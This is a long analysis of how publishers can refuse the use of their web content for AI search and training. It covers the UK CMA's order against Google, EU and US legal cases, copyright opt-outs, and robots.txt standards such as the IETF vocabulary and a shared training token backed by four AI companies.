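According to Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, Google planned from the start to offer the controls worldwide, not only in the UK, and it opened its Search Console setting to all sites on August 31. A site that uses the setting stays eligible for ordinary results, as Maxwell (2026) reported in June in *Google to Add Clearer Sources In AI Searches*. However, it cannot leave AI Overviews and stay in AI Mode, or the reverse. Sites still need Google-Extended to refuse training or use in the Gemini app.

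Liu found that almost no sites used the setting in its first weeks. One reason is that publishers had to decide before they could see what they would lose. Southern (2026) pointed this out in June in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data*, when Google was still not showing how many clicks its AI features sent. In November, some publishers, including the Daily Mail, were still waiting for that information before testing the setting, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*.

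Google released the data on December 1, two days before the deadline, when it began showing clicks and click-through rates from AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search Console. Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026) reported that publishers around the world would get them. Google also announced two other measures. One groups the queries that led to a site's appearances in AI features, and the other gives the site's share of AI impressions, which are occasions when its text or link appears (Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data*). *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reported that neither was available yet when the click data appeared.

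Google said that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, the consultant Wilson-Beales (2026) found that this was not true of most of the sites checked. Between the two periods compared, AI impressions rose on every site, while click-through rates fell on most. Wilson-Beales does not present these sites as a fair sample. Both findings can be true, since Google's figure means that the other half of sites do no better in AI features than in Search overall.

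A click-through rate is also a poor guide to whether a site should opt out of AI Overviews, because it helps a publisher estimate the visits it would lose but not the visits it might gain. In the swimming pool example, the newspaper could use the new data to see the 5 visits it gets from links inside the AI Overview. It could not see the 40 visits that the AI Overview takes away, because Search Console has no record of the same people seeing the same results without the AI Overview.

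By December 3, Google had opened its opt-out from AI search features to all sites and had begun to supply the click data. The control for single pages was not yet due. Outsiders cannot as easily tell whether Google met the rest of the order. Publishers need data on individual visits to judge the quality of the traffic, and dashboard totals do not provide it. Nobody outside Google can observe whether it has stopped fine-tuning its search models on withheld text.

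The CMA will depend on Google's own reports for much of its monitoring. Google must report every six months in the first year, explaining how it has made sure the controls work and giving data on how many publishers use each one. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary, which could provide the first official count of sites that have opted out. Several publishers and Cloudflare also wanted an independent audit at the outset. The CMA decided that Google's reports and the CMA's power to demand evidence would be enough, but kept the option of commissioning an outside expert if it had concerns.

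No figures seem to be public yet on how a site's traffic changes after it opts out. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because the sites that opt out are likely to be those that depend least on Google or have the most exclusive material, and their results may not apply to a typical newspaper. After March 2027, a publisher with many similar pages could measure the effect more reliably by opting out a random half of them and comparing traffic to the two halves.

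### Why the CMA did not order separate crawlers

One proposal in the January consultation would have required separate crawlers for search indexing, AI training and grounding. The CMA has since held that separation would work about as well as improved controls. Its guidance requires it to choose the less burdensome of two equally effective measures, so it based its decision on their costs.

Google estimated that separation would cost it more than £150 million a year directly, mostly to build and run a second crawler and index. It expected to spend more on retraining its models. It also put the cost to websites, hosting companies and delivery networks at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Google called its estimates "directional only", but the CMA thought their broad size was useful evidence.

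The CMA made its own estimate of what websites would pay to send the extra data. In effect, it costed a second crawler that downloads 30% of Google's index each month. The index holds about 100 million gigabytes, so the crawler would download 30 million gigabytes a month, which at 12 US cents a gigabyte comes to about $43 million a year. After allowing for a year's delay and for discounting, the CMA arrived at £25 million a year, or £50 million if the crawler downloaded twice as much.

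These figures are rough. They use the price Google's cloud service charges to send data from Europe to North America, and many websites probably pay less. They also assume that no site blocks the AI crawler. Two large newspaper groups, the Guardian and the owner of the Daily Mail, told the CMA that a second crawler would not noticeably increase their own server load. The CMA replied that small costs add up over all the sites in Google's index.

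The CMA's estimate that Google's extra electricity would cost £30 million to £45 million a year is even weaker. The CMA scaled up Common Crawl's energy use, then multiplied by about 50 because Common Crawl collects mainly text, which makes up only about 2% of a typical page's data. The rest is images, scripts and other files, most of which a crawler gathering text for language models may not need. For text alone, the same method would give less than £1 million a year.

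Separation would still almost certainly cost more than a new setting, because Google would have to maintain a second system instead of adding a choice to the existing one. The cost of Google's other crawlers is a poor guide to the cost of separation, because they make far fewer requests than Googlebot. In figures the CMA cites for May 2025, Googlebot made about half of all crawler requests on the web, and Google's other crawlers together made less than 8%. Google could easily afford the difference, since £150 million is about 0.05% of its parent company's annual turnover. But under the CMA's test, the question is which measure costs less, so a measure that Google can afford may still fail.

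The better objection is that the two remedies are not equally effective. Supporters of separation, including the BBC and the European Publishers Council, said that publishers would have more reason to trust it than a control that Google runs. The CMA answered, correctly it seems, that Google could misuse text internally under either arrangement, so somebody would have to monitor its systems anyway.

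The CMA had a weaker answer to the argument about information. With separate crawlers, a publisher could see how often Google collected its pages for AI. The owner of the Daily Mail and a trade body for magazine publishers told the CMA that this kind of information would be valuable in negotiations with Google. The CMA considered it unnecessary for its aim of letting publishers make an informed choice. Whether it is necessary depends on how much the remedy is meant to improve publishers' bargaining position, which the CMA treats as an expected benefit of the order rather than its aim.

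Microsoft, like Google, called requiring separate crawlers disproportionate, but it also runs a mixed-use crawler and might have faced the same demand next. Cloudflare thought the controls were more complex than separate crawlers but accepted that well-designed controls could still help publishers.

### Payment and publishers' other objections

British publishers' groups generally welcomed the order but asked for more. The News Media Association called it a significant step, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*. The Professional Publishers Association, which represents magazines and specialist publishers, was pleased with the changes on fine-tuning and single pages but noted that the CMA had left out some of its key recommendations (PPA). Steptoe considers the lack of any payment mechanism critical because it limits what the order can achieve in practice.

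The CMA hopes the opt-out will lead Google to pay publishers. If enough valuable sites can opt out, Google has a reason to pay them to stay, and the order expressly lets it negotiate such agreements. Several respondents doubted that publishers would feel able to opt out when AI Overviews are so prominent on the results page. The low use of Google's setting so far supports their doubts, although most of that evidence predates the click data.

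Two academics, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, told the CMA that an opt-out would be ineffective and proposed compulsory licensing instead. They pointed to the EU's copyright directive, which gave press publishers the right to refuse some uses of their text or charge for them. They argued that Google's bargaining power undermined this right, because publishers who needed its traffic could not insist on a fee. If they are right, the British opt-out could fail for the same reason, since it also relies on publishers being willing to refuse Google the use of their text.

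The owner of the Daily Mail and the consumer group Which? urged the CMA to bring forward its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA has said it will do so "if needed", and that it will watch for deals between Google and publishers as a sign that the order is working. It has not said how many deals would be enough, or by when. A lack of deals could mean either that publishers have no leverage or that Google does not value most of their text highly.

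Others objected that the order goes too far. Google argued that it would face heavier restrictions than its AI rivals, and the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, warned of two tiers of obligation. Google must now respect publishers' choices about grounding, while other AI developers need only comply with ordinary copyright law. The CMA replied that other developers do not control the search engine publishers depend on, and that the order should help competition by reducing an advantage Google gets from search.

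### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks EU competition law. It is looking at the terms Google imposes on publishers and at whether privileged access to their text puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage. Magali Eben, a competition lawyer at the University of Glasgow, sees such cases as part of a wider trend of competition authorities taking up disputes over AI's use of content (*The publishers saga continues in the UK*).

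The Commission has a harder task than the CMA, because it must show that Google abused a dominant position. If it does, it can order changes and fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue. The British requirement carries no penalty for anything Google did before June 2026.

Google's opt-out has become part of the EU case. In August 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use it and which commercial factors would influence them (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). If the setting gives publishers a real choice, the Commission may have less reason to order a remedy of its own. But replies were due on August 28 (Stanciuc, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, 2026), three days before Google opened the setting to all sites and three months before the click data appeared,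 so most publishers could describe only their intentions.

*Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October five French publishers' groups added evidence from Google's launch of AI Overviews in France on July 22. The late launch may be useful to the Commission because French publishers had traffic records from before it and could compare them with the same weeks in countries that already had AI Overviews. The Commission has not announced a decision.

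Two other EU decisions against Google, both from July 2026, were made under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms. In one, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search and ordered it to stop favouring nine of them. The decision did not cover AI Overviews, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.

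The other decision concerns rivals' access to search data. Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reported on July 16 that Google would have to share this data with competitors. Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026) reports that rival search engines and AI chatbots can receive daily records for five years at prices based on cost. Google had wanted to use a filter that would have removed more than 90% of unique queries. These queries are often the most useful to a rival, because a small search engine rarely sees an unusual question often enough to learn which page answers it.

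The records cover what people searched for and what they did with the results, but do not include the newspaper's report on the swimming pool. A chatbot company could learn from them that people want to know about the pool and that the newspaper's page satisfies them, but its crawler would still have to fetch the page, and the newspaper could refuse. The decision may therefore narrow Google's lead in search without reducing its advantage in access to publishers' text.

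### The American judgment and Penske's lawsuit

In *United States v. Google*, the Department of Justice asked for a remedy much like the British one. It wanted publishers to be able to keep their text out of Google's AI training and AI answers without losing their place in search. Judge Amit Mehta rejected the request in his remedies opinion of September 2, 2025, despite Collins's testimony.

The refusal fits the government's original case, which was about how Google distributed its search engine and not about how it treated publishers. Mehta's 2024 ruling against Google concerned exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The CMA, by contrast, could base its order on Google's position in search and did not have to connect the order to past misconduct.

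Mehta did order Google to give qualified competitors some data from its search index and data on how users interact with results. A rival can use the index data to learn which pages exist and some information about them, but must still collect the text itself. As in the EU, the remedy helped competitors but not publishers.

Publishers can also sue Google themselves. Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, sued in federal court in Washington in September 2025. Its complaint alleges that Google uses its search monopoly to make publishers supply text for AI Overviews as a condition of appearing in search. Penske also said its revenue from affiliate links, which pay a commission when a reader buys something, had fallen more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024. Google called the claims meritless and said AI Overviews send traffic to a wider range of sites.

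Mehta's finding that Google has a monopoly in search should help Penske with one part of its case. Penske still has to show that requiring publishers to allow AI use in order to be listed in search is unlawful and that this requirement caused its losses, though affiliate revenue can fall for many reasons besides AI Overviews. If Penske won, a court could award damages for Google's past conduct, which no opt-out can provide. A ruling for Google on the legal question would make it harder for other American publishers to bring the same claim.

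## Copyright opt-outs and shared technical signals

The British order binds only Google, whereas copyright law could bind every AI developer. Countries differ, however, on whether copyright law gives a line in robots.txt legal force. In the European Union, a valid refusal can make copying for AI training unlawful. American law has no such rule, so a developer there can argue that its copying is fair use even if the site's owner refused permission.

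### Article 4 and the AI Act

Two articles of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permit text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and other data. Article 3 lets universities, libraries and similar bodies copy works for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot refuse. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for mining of any kind, including commercial, unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. For works published online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of how to do this, and its preamble mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions.

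Suppose a company in Paris copies a local newspaper's report to train a model. Article 4 of the EU copyright directive permits the copy if the page is lawfully accessible and the newspaper has not reserved its rights. If the newspaper had already reserved them in a valid form, the company needs a licence. The reservation may be an ordinary rule in robots.txt. The technical standard doesn't make such a rule binding, but the directive gives it legal force by permitting the copy only if the owner has not objected.

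The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations. According to its preamble, the duty applies wherever the company trained the model. Lawyers dispute how far the EU can apply its copyright rules to copies made outside the EU. Under the Act, the European Commission can enforce the duty from August 2026.

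A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the signatories, but Meta declined to sign. Signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt. They will also follow other machine-readable protocols if either a standards body has adopted them, or copyright owners use them widely and the industry has broadly agreed on them. The code encourages signatories that run search engines to make sure that refusing AI training does not harm a site's place in search.

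The code does not limit how an owner can reserve rights. A company could therefore follow robots.txt and still infringe copyright if a court accepted a reservation the owner had made elsewhere, such as in its terms of service.

### What counts as machine-readable

The leading case on such terms concerns a photograph that LAION, a German non-profit, downloaded from a picture agency's site in 2021 while building a dataset of images and captions. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, forbade automated programs. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION because the copying was for scientific research. The court suggested, without having to decide the point, that terms in ordinary language might count as machine-readable now that AI systems can understand them. The appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but held that the agency's terms had not been machine-readable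 with the technology of 2021.

If other courts follow this reasoning, the same sentence could be invalid as a reservation against a crawler in 2021 but valid against one in 2026. That would greatly increase the amount of reserved text. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, sites whose terms forbade crawling or AI use supplied eight to nine times as many tokens as sites that refused an AI crawler in robots.txt. A court might not read every general ban on crawling as a reservation under Article 4, but this difference is still larger than any change in the number of robots.txt refusals since 2023.

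In October 2024, Dutch news publishers lost a case in an Amsterdam court for a different reason. They had sued HowardsHome, a media-monitoring company. Their robots.txt files refused several AI crawlers by name, including GPTBot, but did not name HowardsHome's crawler, and the court found that they had not validly reserved their rights against the company. On this view, a blocklist protects a newspaper only from the companies on it, and a new developer can rely on Article 4 until the newspaper learns its crawler's name and adds it to the list. An allowlist avoids this problem because it refuses every crawler it does not name.

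The Article 4 exception may also not cover some uses where nobody has opted out. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce. The court held that the exception covers copies made to analyse a work, but not a copy that remains in the model. If higher courts agree, developers will have to prevent memorisation whether or not the owner has opted out.

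In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on which protocols, besides robots.txt, signatories of the code should recognise. With a list, publishers could choose a signal that they knew the large developers had to read, and developers could stop guessing which of the ten or more existing mechanisms might bind them. A court could still accept a signal missing from the list, because the directive lets copyright owners choose how to opt out.

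### The United States and the United Kingdom

American publishers have tried to give robots.txt legal force through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag and Mashable, sued OpenAI in April 2025 and claimed, among other things, that OpenAI had broken this rule by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, reasoning that robots.txt does not control access to a website any more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn.

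The decision matches the technical standard, which treats robots.txt as a request. It suggests that American publishers would have a better claim if a company got past a login or a firewall. The court did not decide whether OpenAI infringed copyright by copying the articles, which depends mostly on fair use.

In June 2025, two federal judges found that training a language model on books could be fair use. William Alsup also held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies, and the company later settled for $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but thought that authors in other cases might win by showing that AI-written books would flood their market. Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as a harm that weighs against fair use. Publishers would like to argue that refusing permission while offering to sell it proves there is a market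 for these licences, which free copying destroys. Neither case concerned web pages that a site had closed to crawlers.

UK law requires permission for most commercial training, because its exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed replacing this with a rule much like Article 4, which would let developers train on a work unless its owner had opted out. Musicians, writers and newspapers campaigned against the plan. It was no longer the government's preferred option in the report on copyright and AI that Parliament required by March 2026.

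The stricter British rule has had little practical effect on models trained abroad. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of the remaining claims, holding that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Residents of a country that requires permission for training can therefore still use models whose developers never asked for it.

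### Naming a use instead of a crawler

Whatever the law, a refusal works better if it states the use that a publisher objects to. In September 2025 Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, a line in robots.txt with separate labels for search, for input to AI systems (which includes grounding) and for AI training. A site that accepts search and refuses training would write:

```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
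Allow: /
```

Cloudflare publishes accompanying text for the line, stating that any restriction is a reservation of rights under Article 4. Cloudflare is thus trying to solve the legal problem as well as the technical one. A draft submitted to the IETF in October 2025 proposed similar categories for search indexing and AI training.

By then the IETF had started its own project, the AI Preferences working group (AIPREF). Work on the EU code partly prompted it, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) by Alissa Cooper, who runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. The group wants publishers to state preferences about the purposes their content is used for, because a rule against a tool such as AI would cover too much. According to an IETF update, search engines use AI throughout their systems, however they present the results. A newspaper that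 refused all AI might unintentionally refuse to let a search engine rank its articles.

The group has struggled to agree on what the purposes are. Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) documents a meeting in Zurich where the group discussed moving from categories based on a system's inputs to categories based on its outputs. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) for the following month describes the group as "back to square one" after its attempt to settle the text failed. By March 2026, the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary, according to IETF minutes (2026).

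The September 2026 version is by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, and has three categories.

| Category | Label | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Training | `train-ai` | Changing the parameters of a generative model | Training models only to rank, classify or do other non-generative work |
| AI Use | `ai-use` | Giving text to a generative model as input, as in grounding | Text that the user supplies directly |
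| Search | `search` | Selecting pages and sending users to them, with links and extracts | Generated summaries |

Under these definitions, an AI Overview is AI Use, although Google calls it part of search and the CMA's notice counts it as a search feature. Many publishers want to appear as a link without supplying text for generated answers, and a newspaper could ask for this by stating `train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y`. A search engine could still train models on the newspaper's articles, because permission for search includes internal processing and overrides the other two categories. It could use those models only in a service that kept to the limits on links, extracts and summaries.

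The AI Use category excludes text that a user provides directly, but the group has not decided whether pasting a page's address counts as providing the page. The decision affects fetchers such as ChatGPT-User. If it does count, a newspaper that sets `ai-use=n` would be objecting when an assistant chooses an article itself, but not when the assistant opens one from an address a reader pasted.

*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), a companion draft, covers where sites put these preferences and would update the robots.txt standard. An early version, described in the IETF's *Content Usage Preferences* (2025), let a site write a new `Content-Usage` line in robots.txt or send it in a header with each page. The header would let a newspaper attach different preferences to two articles in the same directory.

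Neither draft requires anyone to follow a stated preference. Keller and Thomson leave that choice to each recipient, and the group's charter, in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training from its work. The charter scheduled the vocabulary to be sent for approval in August 2026. A month later, the draft still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus.

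### The shared signal of October 30, 2026

On October 30, 2026, four AI companies backed a simpler proposal that deals only with training. Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted it to the IETF that day, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. A site writes an ordinary group of rules, but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would go. Kelley calls such a name a policy token. The draft gives this example:

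```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The site refuses AI training on everything except its press kit. Paths work as they do in rules for crawlers.

The design has a practical advantage over `Content-Signal` and `Content-Usage`. Google's software for reading robots.txt discards lines it does not recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). But a group under an unfamiliar name is still valid, so existing software can read it without a change to the grammar, and the company only has to look up one more name.

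Under the new scheme, a site states a preference about training only if its robots.txt file has a group for the token, and no file had one when Kelley proposed it. An asterisk group never matches the token, so a site that disallows every crawler this way has still stated no preference. The signal also does not stop crawling. A training crawler may fetch the swimming pool story, read the refusal and leave the story out of its dataset, so a newspaper that wants to save bandwidth must keep its rules for individual crawlers.

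A week earlier, Google had described the limits of robots.txt differently. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports on a Google video explaining that the standard covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content. The two positions are consistent if the token is seen as an addition to the standard, as Google-Extended has been since 2023. But the change shows how far companies have moved toward handling rights through a file meant for managing server load.

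#### What each company has promised

None of the four had begun to honour the signal when they announced it, and their promises differ.

| Company | Start | How it will treat a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | As a refusal of training only, with a separate setting for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | As a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the file has its own rule for that token |
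| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | As a refusal of training for foundation models; its existing crawler rules still apply |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has begun | Kelley has said that support across its services will take time |

Google interprets the shared signal as refusing more than training. Google-Extended also covers grounding in Gemini, so a newspaper that uses the signal to refuse training will also disappear from Gemini's answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes Google's John Mueller, who says that sites that specifically allow Google-Extended are eligible for grounding in the Gemini apps. But allowing Google-Extended also permits Google to train on their text. Since the CMA's order ties the fine-tuning of Google's search models to Google-Extended, a shared refusal should at least cover that fine-tuning too.

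An older rule for one company could override a newer rule under the shared token. Suppose the newspaper once wrote a group allowing Google-Extended and now disallows everything under the shared token. Google will follow the company-specific rule and may train on the articles. Keller and Thomson would instead follow the refusal when two statements conflict, unless there was some other way to settle the conflict. Sasson says OpenAI has not explained what it will do if a GPTBot rule conflicts with the shared token, and advises sites to keep the two consistent.

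Microsoft lets publishers separate the uses that Google combines. A newspaper can refuse training and still let Copilot cite its articles. It can also choose a middle setting that allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other companies. Site owners can set these preferences page by page, and a page's own training preference overrides robots.txt.

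The switch carries a risk for sites that rely on Microsoft's old tags. Once Microsoft detects either of the new preferences anywhere on a site, it will ignore the NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE tags on all the site's pages. A newspaper that converts its sports pages first could therefore open its investigative articles to grounding if they still rely on the old tags. Schwartz reports that temporary settings for sites with the old tags will be available from December 15, 2026, until September 30, 2027.

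#### Objections

Cooper emphasises that the proposal has no standing as a standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The working group had already adopted the vocabulary and the companion draft but had not yet considered Kelley's. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, called the companies' decision to back Kelley's draft first "the antithesis" of the standards process (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*).

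Cooper accepts that if the largest search and AI companies read the token and sites use it, it may become the usual signal whatever the IETF decides. That would help publishers who cannot keep up with new crawler names. It would also weaken the working group, because once the companies had the category they could agree on, they would have less reason to compromise on the harder ones.

Cooper's objection about search is more serious. The companies behind almost the entire web search market have endorsed a way to refuse AI training, but not a shared way to allow search while refusing training. A publisher can come close by admitting Googlebot and adding the training token. But it has no way to state, in a form that every search engine reads, that it accepts links and extracts but refuses summaries. The vocabulary's definition of search would express that, and the group had provisionally agreed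 on most of it. Google and Microsoft would have the most to lose if a single line in robots.txt had that meaning.

The signal also doesn't cover grounding, and Cooper notes that the industry's attention has shifted to what systems do when they answer questions. The working group still disagrees about how to define such uses, so Kelley had no settled definition to use. But publishers lose readers mostly to answers that draw on their current articles. Even if a newspaper writes the new token correctly and all four companies obey it, an AI Overview can still summarise the pool story the same afternoon. The newspaper's only recourse is each company's separate controls, and the UK order gives Google's controls legal force.

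Paul Bannister of Raptive called the token "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers or taking it from Common Crawl. That criticism is fair, though Bannister also thought the token had some value as one more control. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes honouring the signal as a "voluntary effort". Meta has not committed to honouring it.

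Abu-Fadel also cites data from ScalePost, a company that tracks AI visibility. In 30 days, crawlers from the four companies made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' properties. Only 0.15% of those requests were for robots.txt, but that is about 1.5 million, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each property. A crawler needs to read the file only about once a day, so the low percentage is not evidence that the companies would miss a new rule.

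The `__usage_ai-training` token could matter more in European courts than in American ones. It is machine-readable and addresses AI training by anyone, so it might have satisfied the Amsterdam court where a list of named crawlers did not. A developer that has never endorsed the token could reply that it follows robots.txt to the letter and that no crawler has that name. Adoption by four of the largest companies makes that reply harder to accept, because it shows that developers can read the token. The Commission could remove most of the doubt by naming the token as an accepted signal.

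### Opt-out or opt-in

Springer also objected that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. Strictly, a site with no group for the token has stated no preference, and Keller and Thomson's vocabulary likewise records silence as "unknown" without specifying what should follow. In practice, a developer that finds no refusal will usually train on the text. Under an opt-in rule, which Digital Content Next and many authors would prefer, the developer would have to leave the text out until somebody agreed to its use.

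People who favour an opt-in rule say that the work should fall on the company that wants the text, and that a local newspaper should not have to learn about tokens to keep rights it already has. The owner of a text also often does not control the site's robots.txt file. A freelance writer whose article appears on a magazine's site cannot edit the magazine's robots.txt, which records only the server operator's stated preferences. Defenders of opt-out answer that much of the web has no identifiable owner to ask, and that small developers could never afford to ask every owner.

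Opt-out and opt-in rules would also produce different mixtures of text, because an opt-out rule allows training on sites that state no preference, while an opt-in rule forbids it. Most sites have no rules for AI crawlers. If training required written permission from each site, most of the web would immediately become unavailable, including old forums, hobby pages and the sites of people who have died. The loss would be far larger than the one Fan and colleagues tested, so their results are not evidence that an opt-in rule would do little harm.

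The effect of an opt-in rule on reliability depends on which sites would bother to agree. If 100 reputable news sites and 100 misinformation sites refused at the rates Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found, an opt-out rule would leave about 40 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites, so reputable sites would make up 31% of what remains. If 10% of the reputable sites agreed under an opt-in rule, 10 would remain, and their share of the total would depend on how many misinformation sites also agreed.

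| Misinformation sites that opt in | Sites left | Reputable share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 67% |
| 10% | 20 | 50% |
| 23% | 33 | 30% |
| 50% | 60 | 17% |

The opt-in rule gives a better mixture only if fewer than about 23% of the misinformation sites opt in. Many probably wouldn't, since most seem to have given AI crawlers little thought. But a propaganda network that wants machines to read its pages could add the permission to all of its sites in an afternoon. An opt-in rule would therefore remove careless misinformation more effectively than deliberate propaganda. The example counts sites, and a network that publishes millions of articles would make up a larger share if it counted pages.

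The Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed text, is the closest thing to a test of a general opt-in rule. It has plenty of academic and official writing but is short of everyday web pages. An opt-in rule might shift training data the same way, and also toward text from companies that want AI systems to recommend their products.

Developers that could afford licences would regain some of the lost journalism, so the quality of their training data would depend more on their budgets than it does now. Collective licences at published prices could reduce the gap between richer and poorer developers if enough publishers joined.

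Hosting companies and software platforms may shape the default more than legislators do. They refuse training on their customers' behalf for most of the Czech sites that opt out and for users of Cloudflare's managed robots.txt. In these cases, an opt-out law already works much like an opt-in one, because somebody must change a setting before a developer may train. By contrast, if a site that has refused grounding through its old tags does nothing by March 1, 2027, Microsoft will treat its pages as open to grounding.
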